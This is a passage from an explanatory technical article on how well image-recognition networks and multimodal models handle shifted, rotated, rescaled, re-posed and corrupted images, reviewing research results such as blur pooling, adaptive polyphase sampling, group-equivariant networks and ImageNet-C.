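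For a map to be shiftable, the Shannon-Nyquist sampling theorem requires a sampling frequency at least twice the highest frequency in the map. With a stride of two, this means that any pattern in the map must repeat every four positions or more slowly. Sampling turns faster patterns into slower ones that weren't in the map, an effect called aliasing. For example, the map 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 becomes either 1, 1, 1 or 0, 0, 0, depending on where the sampling starts.

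Without shiftability, exact invariance holds only for shifts that are a multiple of the network's total subsampling factor. Azulay and Weiss put this factor at 60 for InceptionResNetV2, so only about one shift in 3,600 (60 × 60) preserves exact invariance. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) reports the same periodic pattern in VGG-type networks. Averaging over the whole final map made these networks much less sensitive to shifts, but bands of errors remained. Accuracy recovered when the shift was a multiple of the pooling width.

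### Why blurring doesn't guarantee invariance

In a linear network, enough blurring before each subsampling step would solve the problem. But deep networks also have non-linear steps, which can create new high frequencies after the blur.

In the example above, the kept values were 0, 0.5, 0 for the original picture and 0, 0.25, 0.25 for the shifted one, so their sums were equal. Suppose the next layer subtracts 0.3 from each value and replaces negative results with zero. The original becomes 0, 0.2, 0 and the shifted version becomes 0, 0, 0, so the sums differ again. Azulay and Weiss give a similar example with a wider filter, and another with an ideal filter that removes every frequency above the limit. Whether a blurred network is invariant therefore depends on the weights it has learned.

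Two of their experiments support this account. In the first, they trained classifiers on the features at different depths of a network. A one-pixel shift changed the label less than 5% of the time in the early layers, but more often in deeper ones. In the second, they trained a small network with no subsampling on CIFAR-10. It was perfectly invariant to shifts, even for shrunken pictures on black canvases, a kind of image it wasn't trained on, and it was about as accurate as a similar network with subsampling (roughly 80%). But removing subsampling takes too much computation for large pictures, because every layer then has to process the full grid.

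### Photographers centre their subjects

A network could still learn smooth, shiftable features, and so become invariant, because standard training shows it random crops of each photograph, with the same object at many positions. Azulay and Weiss argue that training rewards the network only for treating shifted copies of the training images alike, and that these images are much less varied than they seem. They marked the eyes of the Tibetan terriers in ImageNet and found that nearly all the photographs were close-ups with the dog's face in the centre.

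If this explanation is right, networks should be less stable on unusual pictures. Azulay and Weiss used a network's features to measure how closely each test photograph resembled its ten nearest neighbours in the training set. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the label of the most typical photographs, but it changed the label of the least typical ones nearly 30% of the time. Every picture in this test was an ordinary crop, so the result also helps to answer the objection about black canvases.

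Near-ties between the top two classes may be more common in unusual photographs, but they can't be the whole explanation, because the top class's probability also changed more on average for these photographs.

Similarly, in Azulay and Weiss's CIFAR-10 experiments, training on shrunken pictures made networks more stable mainly at the sizes they had trained on.

### Blurring before subsampling

Engineers once considered blurring and max pooling to be alternatives, and max pooling usually gave better accuracy. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) showed how to combine them. Max pooling with stride two is the same as taking the maximum at every position and then discarding every other result, so the blur can go between these two steps.

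Zhang's example is the repeating signal 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Max pooling over pairs gives 0, 1, 0, 1, but after a one-step shift it gives 1, 1, 1, 1. If the blur filter (1, 2, 1)/4 is applied between taking the maximums and subsampling, the result is 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 before the shift and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 after it. These are much closer to each other, and both add up to 3, whereas the unblurred results add up to 2 and 4.

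Zhang measured consistency, the share of images that a classifier labels the same way at two random shifts. On ImageNet, blurring with the filter (1, 4, 6, 4, 1)/16 raised ResNet-50's consistency by 2.1 percentage points, while doubling the number of layers raised it by only 0.6. Accuracy on unshifted images also rose by 0.7 to 0.9 points, depending on the filter, although blurring discards detail.

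The same blur filter had a larger effect on a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10 without shifted images, raising its consistency from 88.1% to 96.3%. Training on shifted images without any blur did about as well (96.6%), and combining the two reached 98.4%.

Azulay and Weiss then tested Zhang's ImageNet networks with their own methods. Shifting a small photograph by one pixel on a black canvas still changed the label about 15% of the time, and up to 20% of the time for the least typical crops.

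A network might also learn to blur by itself, but only in layers with kernels at least two pixels wide, as Vasconcelos, Romijnders and colleagues (2021) point out in *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks*. ResNets contain shortcut connections that subsample with 1×1 kernels, and these layers can't learn to blur from any amount of training data. Vasconcelos and colleagues added fixed filters mainly in such places. Their network was more accurate than Zhang's version on both ordinary and altered images, and it used fewer and smaller filters.

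### Choosing which positions to keep

Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, solve the problem without blurring. A layer with a stride of two can keep either the odd or the even positions of a one-dimensional map, or any one of four such grids in an image. Shifting the image only moves the values from one grid to another. Their method, adaptive polyphase sampling, keeps the grid whose squared values have the largest sum.

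For the map 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, the layer keeps the odd positions and gets 0, 1, 0. For the shifted map 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, it keeps the even positions and again gets 0, 1, 0. The two outputs match in every value, not just in their sum, so the later non-linear steps can't make them differ.

Chaman and Dokmanić tested versions of ResNet-18 on ImageNet with circular shifts, where pixels that leave one side of the image reappear on the other. Consistency was 80.4% for the ordinary network, 87.9% with the strongest blur and 100% with adaptive sampling. The adaptive network was also about two points more accurate than the ordinary one on unshifted images. *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022) replaces the largest-sum rule with one the network learns during training.

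Unlike learned invariance, this guarantee also holds for unfamiliar images. When Chaman and Dokmanić turned the CIFAR-10 test images upside down, consistency fell from 97.8% to 84.9% for a network trained on shifted images and from 98.2% to 89.2% for one that used blurring. It stayed at 100% with adaptive sampling. But the adaptive network labelled only 45% of the upside-down images correctly and gave each of the rest the same wrong label at every position.

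The guarantee depends on circular shifts, which cameras don't produce. When a camera turns slightly, one column of pixels leaves the picture and a new one enters on the other side. The altered border affects nearby features, and each layer spreads the difference further inward. In a CIFAR-10 test with randomly placed crops and zero padding, adaptive sampling and the strongest blur each gave ResNet-18 a consistency of 95.1%, compared with 90.8% for the ordinary network. Combining them gave 96.3%.

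### Transformers have the same problem

A vision transformer subsamples in its first step, when it cuts the picture into patches. With patches 16 pixels wide, a one-pixel shift changes the contents of every patch. Rojas-Gomez, Lim and colleagues (2023), in *Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant*, identify further causes in several designs, including the vectors that encode position, the fixed windows in which some transformers compute attention, and the merging of neighbouring patches. They made each of these steps adapt to the picture, for instance by comparing all possible patch grids and keeping the one with the highest score. With these changes, the models' predictions were essentially perfectly consistent under circular shifts.

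*Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Soselia and colleagues, 2023) used a similar method. Under random shifts of up to 15 pixels, consistency was 86.6% for a small ViT, 85.6% for a larger one and 91.3% for Twins, a transformer that uses windows. The method raised all three to 100%. The unmodified Twins' accuracy fell from 80.6% to 79.9% under random shifts, but to 62.4% under the most harmful of a set of small shifts.

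Adaptive grids work less well when the picture moves by half a pixel, because the new samples fall at positions between the old ones and none of the grids contains the original set. *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) therefore returns to filtering. It blurs before each subsampling step and applies the non-linear steps at a higher resolution, which leaves room for the new frequencies they create until another filter removes them. Its attention compares feature channels instead of patches, by multiplying two channels at each position and adding up the products. A shift moves both channels together, so the total stays the same.

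| Version of XCiT-Small | Clean accuracy | Consistency, whole pixels | Consistency, half pixels | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% | 69 hours |
| Adaptive grid | 81.3% | 100% | 94.0% | 98 hours |
| Alias-free | 81.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 487 hours |

These figures are also for circular shifts. With more realistic shifts of up to six pixels, the alias-free version lost some accuracy but still did better than the other two, as well as ViT, Swin and CvT (a transformer with convolutional layers). The alias-free version's main drawback is that it takes seven times as long to train.

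### How often do large models change their answers?

*Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) tested whether training on very large collections of images solves the problem. Shifman and Weiss resized photographs to 256×256 pixels, cut out a 224×224 window and moved it as a turning camera would. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs in which every possible window contained the object.

Their models included OpenCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on two billion captioned images, and DINOv2, which learned from a large collection of unlabeled images. AFC is a convolutional network that uses the same alias-free approach as Michaeli and Soudry's transformer. The table shows how often the label changed after a random one-pixel shift, the most harmful one-pixel shift, and the most harmful shift of up to nine pixels.

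| Model | Random, 1 pixel | Worst, 1 pixel | Worst, up to 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.5% | 13.6% | 30.2% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 2.1% | 5.7% | 14.4% |
| OpenCLIP | 5.6% | 14.6% | 34.8% |
| DINOv2 | 2.4% | 6.6% | 15.8% |
| AFC | 1.0% | 2.7% | 12.3% |

Newer models can be much more stable than ResNet-50, but web-scale training alone isn't enough, since OpenCLIP changes its label as often as ResNet-50 does. This may be partly because Shifman and Weiss obtained OpenCLIP's labels by comparing its features with those of labelled images, whereas they trained a linear classifier for most of the other models. ConvNeXt-L, which was trained only on ImageNet, is slightly more stable than DINOv2. AFC is the most stable, although its stability is guaranteed only for circular shifts.

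Shifman and Weiss's headline result is that a one-pixel shift significantly changes the representation, not necessarily the label, of about 40% of images in the best models. They used each model's features to find the most similar picture among 1,300 others of the same class, and counted how often some one-pixel shift changed which picture was most similar. For DINOv2, this happened with 38% of the images. The test is very strict, because two of the 1,300 pictures may be almost equally similar to the original, but it is relevant to systems that use the features for purposes other than classification.

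They also propose a repair that needs no retraining. A fixed scoring rule rates every 140×140 window of the picture, and the model classifies only the window with the highest score. After a one-pixel shift, nearly all the same windows are still available, so the rule usually picks the same one. If the best window is equally likely to be anywhere, the chance that some shift of up to Δ pixels alters the choice is at most

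1 − ((n − k + 1 − 2Δ) / (n − k + 1 + 2Δ))²

for a picture n pixels wide and a window k pixels wide. With n = 224, k = 140 and Δ = 1, this is 1 − (83/87)², or about 9%. The label changes less often than that, since the model usually gives neighbouring windows the same label. For DINOv2, the rate under the worst one-pixel shift fell from 6.6% to about 1.3%, while accuracy fell from 84.1% to between 82.4% and 82.7%, depending on the scoring rule. The benefit shrinks with distance, and under the worst shift of up to nine pixels the label still changed for about 10% of images.

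Shifting a picture can also change a multimodal model's answer. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, asked models short questions about photographs and shifted each photograph sideways by up to 16 pixels, in steps of four. At least one shift changed the answer for 19% of images with GPT-4o, 17% with Gemini 2.0 Flash, and between 11% and 24% with each of five open models. A single shift changed between 4% and 8% of the answers, depending on the model.

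These rates aren't directly comparable with those for classifiers. The questions came from a benchmark designed to be hard for such models, the shifts were circular, and much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. But the failures were concentrated in certain images. If each of the eight shifts had independently changed 8% of GPT-4o's answers, about 49% of images would have been affected, but only 19% were.

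## How well are rotated and rescaled objects recognised?

Convolution helps a network recognise shifted objects because it applies the same kernel at every position. It does not help with rotated or resized objects, because the network never rotates or rescales the kernel. For example, turning a picture by 90 degrees makes its vertical edges horizontal, so a kernel that detects vertical edges stops responding to them. The network can detect them only if it has learned a separate kernel for horizontal edges, and nothing in its design connects the two kernels.

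Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, derive the general rule. If f is the picture, ψ the kernel, R a rotation by 90 degrees and ⋆ the operation of sliding a kernel over a picture, then

(Rf) ⋆ ψ = R(f ⋆ R⁻¹ψ)

Applying a kernel to a rotated picture gives the same result as rotating the kernel the opposite way, applying it to the original picture and then rotating the output. If a network learns all four rotated copies of each kernel, its feature maps as a set still rotate with the picture, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee this.

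Changes in size cause a similar problem. A kernel three pixels wide can span a thin pen stroke and respond to both of its edges. When the digit doubles in size, the same kernel fits inside the stroke and may detect no edge.

Complete invariance to rotation isn't always desirable. A classifier that gave every rotated copy of a digit the same label could tell a 6 from a 9 only by small differences in how people write them. Experimenters therefore usually limit the angle, or use pictures whose labels don't depend on it.

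### Small rotations, on average and at worst

Engstrom and colleagues limited rotations to 30 degrees in either direction and shifts to about 10% of the picture's width, which is 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 for ImageNet. These changes are too small to turn a 6 into a 9. The table gives the accuracy of their standard networks, with worst-case accuracy over the grid in the last three columns.

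| | Clean | Random rotation and shift | Every shift | Every rotation | Every combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 94.2% | 89.8% | 71.0% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 60.9% | 66.2% | 24.7% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.4% | 60.4% | 45.0% | 31.4% |

Random transformations alone lower the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by almost 32 percentage points and the ImageNet network's by almost 13, so the problem doesn't depend on an attacker. Rotations lower accuracy more than shifts do in all three datasets.

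Testing rotations and shifts separately can miss many failures. On MNIST, 89.8% of the digits pass the test with every shift and 71.0% pass the test with every rotation, so at least 60.8% pass both. Only 26.0% pass when shifts and rotations are combined, so at least a third of all the digits fail only under a combination.

Rotating a picture pushes its corners out of the frame and leaves black gaps, but this loss of content can't be the main cause of the errors. Engstrom and colleagues trained and tested networks on pictures with black borders wide enough to keep all the original content in view, and worst-case accuracy was still only 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet.

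Training on random rotations and shifts raised worst-case accuracy to 95.8% on MNIST and 58.9% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it raised worst-case accuracy by only 1.5 points and lowered clean accuracy by 10 points. Engstrom and colleagues got better results on ImageNet by drawing ten random transformations of each training picture and training on the one the network handled worst. This raised worst-case accuracy to 52.8% with no loss of clean accuracy, but training took about six times as long. Taking a majority vote over several randomly transformed copies of each test picture raised worst-case accuracy further, to 56%.

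### Why gradient search misses failures

A gradient search starts at a random rotation and shift, then repeatedly makes the small adjustment that would increase the network's loss the most. This works well for finding harmful changes to individual pixels but badly for rotations, because the loss rises and falls many times as the angle changes.

Suppose a network's loss on one picture is 0.2 at 0 degrees of rotation, 0.6 at 4 degrees, 0.3 at 8 degrees and 2.5 at 20 degrees, where the network gives the wrong label. A search that starts at 2 degrees and follows the rising loss stops at 4, because the loss falls on both sides. A grid search tries every angle on its list, including 20 degrees, and finds the failure there.

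Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss for several pictures and found many low peaks of this kind. For MNIST digits they also found large flat regions with no slope to follow. The angles that fooled the ImageNet networks often formed separate bands, with correct answers in between.

After 200 steps, gradient search put the standard CIFAR-10 network's worst-case accuracy at 62.7%, while grid search put it at 2.8%. For the ImageNet network trained on random rotations and shifts, gradient search left accuracy at 66.05%, slightly above the clean accuracy of 65.96%, whereas grid search lowered it to 32.9%. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* also found that grid search was the most effective attack. Grid search is practical here because a rotation and a shift involve only three numbers, whereas a similar grid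 over all the pixel values of a picture would be impossibly large.

### Digits that the network has only seen upright

The affNIST test measures whether a network trained on untransformed MNIST digits can recognise transformed ones. The training digits are placed at random on a black background of 40 by 40 pixels. The test digits are rotated by up to 20 degrees, sheared by up to 45 degrees, stretched or shrunk by up to 20% in each direction, and shifted by up to 8 pixels.

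On this test, the capsule network outperformed a convolutional network with equal clean accuracy, and this once looked like strong evidence for capsules. *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network* added more networks to the comparison, all with a clean accuracy of about 99.22%.

| Network | Parameters | Accuracy on affNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Original convolutional baseline | 35.4 million | 66% |
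| Capsule network | 13.5 million | 79% |
| Capsule network without routing | 13.5 million | 81.8% |
| Capsule network without routing, shared matrices | 7.5 million | 93.2% |
| Convolutional network with global average pooling | 5.3 million | 94.1% |

The main difference is whether the later layers have separate weights for each position. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Improving the Robustness of Capsule Networks to Image Affine Transformations*, explain how such weights make the capsule network fail. Each small capsule covers one fixed region of the picture and has its own matrix, which is trained only on the parts of digits that appear in that region. If a rotation moves a stroke into a region where no such stroke appeared during training, the matrix there has not been trained to process it. Gu and Tresp let all the small capsules share their matrices and removed routing, which raised accuracy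 from 79% to 93.2%.

The original baseline has the same weakness, because its fully connected layers also use a separate weight for each position. Global average pooling replaces each feature map with its average, so a stroke contributes equally wherever it lies. Averaging doesn't make the network invariant to rotation, since the kernels still respond differently to a slanted stroke. It is probably enough for this test because a stroke turned by 20 degrees still looks much like the original, but it might not be enough at 90 degrees.

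Kernel size explains much of the capsule network's original advantage. The baseline had 5×5 kernels and the capsule network had 9×9 kernels. With 5×5 kernels in both, the capsule network scored 70.3% and the baseline 66.1%, while the network with average pooling scored 91.0%. (Their clean accuracies ranged from 98.2% to 99.2%, so this comparison is slightly less exact.)

Capsule networks have a mixed record on more complicated pictures. In *RobCaps*, Marchisio, De Marco and colleagues (2023) made similar test sets from traffic signs and CIFAR-10. ResNet20, an ordinary convolutional network, scored higher than a deep capsule network on the traffic signs (89.8% to 81.1%) and on affNIST (96.4% to 87.6%), but lower on CIFAR-10 (75.8% to 78.7%). These results only weakly support the paper's conclusion that capsules improve robustness to affine transformations.

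In theory, rotating an object changes the direction of a capsule's vector but not its length, which represents the probability that the object is present. Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* and found that the lengths changed more as the transformations became stronger. They also report that the best capsule network at the time reached 60% accuracy on ImageNet, while the best convolutional networks and transformers reached 90% or more.

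### Building rotation into a network

Instead of hoping that a network learns rotated copies of its kernels, a designer can supply them. The aim is equivariance, which means that transforming the picture changes the network's internal features in a predictable way:

Φ(Tx) = T′Φ(x)

Here x is the picture, Φ is the network up to some layer, T is the transformation of the picture and T′ is the matching transformation of the features. Invariance is the special case where T′ changes nothing.

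Cohen and Welling's network achieves this for rotations by multiples of 90 degrees.

1. In the first layer, the network makes four copies of each learned kernel, turned by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. It slides all four over the picture, so each kernel produces four feature maps.
2. In later layers, a kernel has a separate grid of weights for each of the four orientations in its input. To turn such a kernel by 90 degrees, the network turns every grid and also moves it to the next orientation in the cycle. Again it applies all four versions.
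3. At the end, the network pools over orientations as well as positions, for instance by keeping the largest value.

For a first-layer kernel ψ and a picture f with one channel, the output at position x after r quarter turns is

H(r, x) = Σ_y f(y) · ψ(R_r⁻¹(y − x))

where R_r is the rotation by r quarter turns. Suppose the strongest responses in the four maps are 5, 1, 0 and 2. If the picture turns by 90 degrees, each map turns with it and takes the next place in the cycle, so the strongest responses become 2, 5, 1 and 0. The maximum is 5 in both cases.

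Pooling over orientations in every layer would be simpler, but Cohen and Welling point out that invariant features can't show whether the parts of an object are arranged correctly. A face with its mouth upside down, for example, could produce the same features as a normal face.

Cohen and Welling's network had an error of 2.28% on randomly rotated MNIST digits, the best result at the time. Its 12,000 training digits were also rotated at random, so the result shows that a network with built-in rotation can learn rotated digits from relatively few examples. It isn't evidence that the network can generalise from upright digits to rotated ones. A related design had an error of 6.46% on CIFAR-10, or 4.19% with data augmentation.

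Cohen and Welling describe the computational overhead as negligible, which is fair for turning the kernels but not for computing the extra feature maps. An ordinary layer with K input maps and K output maps has K² grids of weights. A rotation-equivariant layer can keep the same number of weights by using half as many kernels, but each kernel produces four maps, giving 2K maps. Computing 2K maps from 2K others takes four times as many multiplications as computing K from K.

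*Exploiting Learned Symmetries in Group Equivariant Convolutions* (2021) uses the weights more efficiently by letting the orientations within a kernel share one grid. With a similar number of parameters, this version was significantly more accurate on rotated digits than Cohen and Welling's, and it remained so when there was less training data.

The guarantee covers only the rotations built into the network. *Symmetries in PAC-Bayesian Learning* (2025) describes a version with eight orientations, which is equivariant for multiples of 45 degrees and only approximately equivariant for the angles in between. Adding orientations makes the gaps between them smaller but requires more computation.

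Building rotation into a network is most useful when images have no natural upright position. *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (2018) applies this to microscope images of tissue, using eight rotated and mirrored versions of each kernel. In a network that reads text, pooling over these eight versions at the end would make "b", "d", "p" and "q" very hard to tell apart.

### Training at one size and testing at others

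Handling changes in scale requires a different construction, because enlarging a picture adds pixels and shrinking it removes detail. *Scale-covariant and scale-invariant Gaussian derivative networks* (Tony Lindeberg, 2020) builds kernels from Gaussian derivatives. The network blurs the picture with a bell-shaped filter of width σ, then measures how steeply the brightness rises or falls in each direction (the first derivatives) and how quickly that slope changes (the second derivatives). Training sets only the weight given to each measurement.

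The measurements also need rescaling. When a picture doubles in size, its brightness changes half as steeply, because the same change extends over twice as many pixels. The network therefore multiplies each first derivative by σ and each second derivative by σ². If brightness rises by 0.25 per pixel and σ is 2, the rescaled first derivative is 0.5. At double the size, brightness rises by 0.125 per pixel, and a filter with σ = 4 again gives 0.5.

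The complete network consists of several copies, called scale channels, which share their weights but use different values of σ. Suppose the channels with σ = 1, 2 and 4 give a class the scores 0.3, 0.9 and 0.4. If the object doubles in size, the 0.3 moves to the channel with σ = 2 and the 0.9 to the channel with σ = 4. The maximum is still 0.9, unless the channel with σ = 1 now gives a higher score. If the object doubles in size again, the 0.9 is lost because it would move to a channel with σ = 8, which the network doesn't have.

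In *Scale generalisation properties of extended scale-covariant and scale-invariant Gaussian derivative networks*, Perzanowski and Lindeberg (2024) trained these networks on Fashion-MNIST clothing images and on CIFAR-10 at one size, then tested them at sizes from half to double the original. The networks generalised fairly well across this range. On another dataset with objects of varying sizes, they did better at sizes not seen in training than any other type of network for which results were available.

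Perzanowski and Lindeberg also found that averaging over the channels sometimes worked better than taking the maximum, because the average uses evidence from several scales. Weights from a network with one scale channel can be copied into every channel of a multi-channel network, but training all the channels together gave much better results at new sizes.

The method requires a lot of computation because every channel runs the whole network and none of the layers subsample. It also can't restore detail lost in shrinking. A CIFAR-10 image at half size is only 16 pixels wide, and some objects may be unrecognisable at that size.

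### Turning the object instead of the picture

Rotating a photograph in its own plane moves its contents and hides only the corners. Turning the object in depth, for instance to show a chair from below, hides some surfaces and reveals others. Software can't produce this new view with an affine transformation or any other rearrangement of the original pixels, so the usual remedy of training on rotated copies is much harder to apply.

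In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) tested 38 networks on computer-generated pictures of 17 objects, including a fire engine, a park bench and a rocking chair. They rotated each object around one of three axes and placed it on three backgrounds. Compared with views within 10 degrees of upright, unusual poses lowered the networks' accuracy by 14.5% to 45.5%, averaging 29.5%. These figures probably overstate the typical loss somewhat, because Abbas and Deny chose objects that a ResNet-50 recognised more than 90% of the time when upright.

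Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, which was trained on 300 million images, had the smallest drop. SWAG, which was trained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures, did worse. One likely reason is that Noisy Student's training included rotated and sheared copies of its images, whereas SWAG's included only crops and mirror images.

Rotation in depth was slightly harder than rotation in the plane for most networks, and the hardest angle in depth was 90 degrees. Noisy Student was very robust to rotation of the whole image, which was part of its training. It was less robust when the object rotated in the plane against an upright background, and least robust when the object rotated in depth.

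When an object was rotated, weaker networks did better if the background stayed upright, probably because they used it to help identify the object's class. But the best networks did better if the background turned with the object, which suggests that a mismatch between the two angles caused some of their errors.

Accuracy fell further when Abbas and Deny combined the changes, rotating objects around all three axes and also resizing them. It was between 24.5% and 78.2% lower than for upright objects. For most networks, accuracy on the combined changes was close to the product of the accuracies for each change alone. For example, a network that is right 80% of the time on rotated objects and 70% of the time on resized ones would be right about 56% of the time on objects with both changes. If this rule holds more widely, a network with moderate weaknesses to several kinds of change would have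 a serious weakness to all of them together.

The networks had less difficulty with real images. Abbas and Deny also tested them on about 10,000 frames from videos that people filmed while walking around everyday objects. Average accuracy was only 5.2% lower than on ordinary photographs of the same classes, and four networks trained on very large datasets did almost equally well on both. But people walking around a chair rarely film it from below, so these videos contain few of the most difficult views.

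### How much time do people need?

*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) compared networks with 24 people on 147 rendered pictures of 51 objects. Each question offered two labels, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Half of the people saw the picture for 40 milliseconds and the other half for 150, before flickering noise replaced it to interrupt further processing. Everyone also answered with no time limit, taking 2 seconds on average.

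| | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| SWAG, the best of the five | 100% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4 with vision | 100% | 79.7% |
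| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

People given unlimited time recognised objects in unusual poses as accurately as in usual ones, while the vision networks' accuracy fell by about a third, to 67.1%. Guessing alone would score 50%, so a viewer who recognised only 34% of the objects and guessed the rest would do about as well as the networks.

However, the choice of pictures put the networks at a disadvantage. Almost half of the unusual poses were ones that Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2 had misclassified, and for these the incorrect answer choice was the label it had given. The five other networks scored 54.2% on these poses and 80.0% on the poses that EfficientNet had recognised, while people with unlimited time did almost perfectly on both. In Abbas and Deny's tests, EfficientNet failed on roughly 15% of poses. Weighting the two groups to match that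 rate gives the five networks a score of about 76%, which would reduce the gap with people from 32 points to about 23.

After seeing an image for only 40 milliseconds, people were about as accurate as the networks, but the networks' mistakes were more similar to one another's than to people's. Every network mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matches, while most people recognised it. The networks all recognised a jellyfish that most people got wrong, perhaps because they had time to see only its outline, which resembles a lampshade.

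Ollikka and colleagues suggest that people use the extra time to gather more evidence or to send signals back and forth within the visual system. The five vision networks can't do this, since each processes a picture in a single pass of fixed length.

In 2024, the multimodal Gemini models recognised objects in unusual poses as well as people with unlimited time did. The reason is less clear. The language models could consider both labels while examining the picture, whereas the vision networks scored all 1,000 ImageNet classes and the researchers then compared two of the scores. Gemini may also have trained on more views of objects, or even on these particular ones, because the 3D models were available online. The wording of the question also mattered slightly, as a different prompt lowered Gemini's accuracy on the harder poses from 95% to 91%.

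### Naming an object and naming its orientation

A model can recognise an upside-down chair even if it cannot detect that the chair is upside down. If a classifier's features were perfectly invariant to rotation, they would contain no information about orientation. Poor results on orientation questions therefore don't show that a model misidentifies rotated objects.

In *RotBench*, Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) rotated photographs by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees counter-clockwise and asked multimodal models to choose the correct angle. The results below are for 50 photographs, each shown in all four orientations.

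| | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 65% | 85% | 21% |
| o3 | 100% | 45% | 70% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 50% | 72% | 40% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 41% | 81% | 59% |

The human scores are slightly inflated because Niu and colleagues discarded photographs that most of their human judges got wrong, but the gap is far too large for this to explain.

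GPT-5's two sideways scores add up to 100%, as we would expect from a model that always detects when a picture is on its side but can't distinguish the two directions. If such a model answers "90 degrees" for 41% of sideways pictures regardless of the direction, it scores 41% on one direction and 59% on the other. The sums for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are close to this, at 93% and 90%. In a simpler test with two possible answers, GPT-4o answered "counter-clockwise" more than 80% of the time, whichever way the photograph had turned.

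Niu and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, on 1,000 other photographs, which didn't fix the problem. The model learned to recognise upside-down pictures about 80% of the time, but its accuracy on pictures turned sideways in one direction rose only when its accuracy on those turned the other way fell.

A voting method did help. It turns the photograph by a further 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, asks the model how far each version is rotated, subtracts the added angle from each answer and takes the most common result. Two of the four versions are always upright or upside down, the cases GPT-4o handles best. Voting raised its accuracy from 65% to 88% at 90 degrees and from 21% to 86% at 270 degrees, but lowered it from 87% to 86% on upright pictures and from 85% to 80% on upside-down ones. The method needs four queries per picture. OpenAI and Google have since released much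 stronger models than those in the table, so the scores reflect performance in 2025, not current performance.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, showed nine open multimodal models a picture and asked what it would show after a 180-degree rotation. One part of the test used 342 short character strings that become other readable strings when rotated, as a 6 becomes a 9. Six of the models read both the original and the rotated strings with at least 93% accuracy, but none of the nine predicted the rotated string more than 6.1% of the time.

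The high reading scores don't show that the models are robust to rotation, because a rotated 6 is an ordinary 9 and the models never had to read an upside-down character. The other part of the test is more informative. It used 68 drawings and icons that can represent something different when upside down, and every model was 12 to 19 points less accurate on the rotated version. Some of that loss may come from the pictures themselves, if what they show upside down is less obvious than what they show upright.

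The failure to predict rotated strings doesn't seem to be mainly a problem of vision. Wang and colleagues also gave the strings as typed text to the models that accept it. These models could repeat the strings but struggled to work out what they would become after a rotation, especially when a string had more than one character.

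## How much do noise, blur, weather and compression cost, and why?

A standard ResNet-50 labels 76% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, but only about 39% when noise, blur, weather effects or digital damage degrades them. The 39% is an average over ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark of corrupted images. Most of these corruptions leave the object in place with its outline intact, so they must cause errors for different reasons than shifts and rotations do.

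### Building ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote software that applies 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation images. They sorted the corruptions into four groups:

- **Noise:** Gaussian noise, which appears in low light; shot noise, which comes from the random arrival of light particles; and impulse noise, the scattered wrong pixels that bit errors can cause.
- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, motion, and zoom (a camera moving quickly towards the object).
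- **Weather:** snow, frost on a lens or window, fog, and changes in brightness.
- **Digital:** changes in contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions at five severities each, giving 75 altered copies of every image. The software randomizes the details where it can, so each image gets a different fog pattern. It saves the results as lightly compressed JPEG files, so a noisy image also has slight compression damage.

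Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train networks on the benchmark's 15 corruptions, and to say so clearly if they do. A network trained on all 15 could score well without being any better at handling a new one. They allow training on other distortions. The benchmark also provides four extra corruptions for choosing settings during development: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and changes in colour saturation.

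### Three corruptions as arithmetic

Gaussian noise adds an independent random number to every pixel value. With brightness running from 0 to 1,

x′(u) = clip(x(u) + σ·n(u))

where n(u) comes from the standard normal distribution, σ sets the strength, and "clip" moves anything below 0 or above 1 back to the nearest limit.

In a simple model of defocus, each pixel becomes the average of the N pixels within a distance r:

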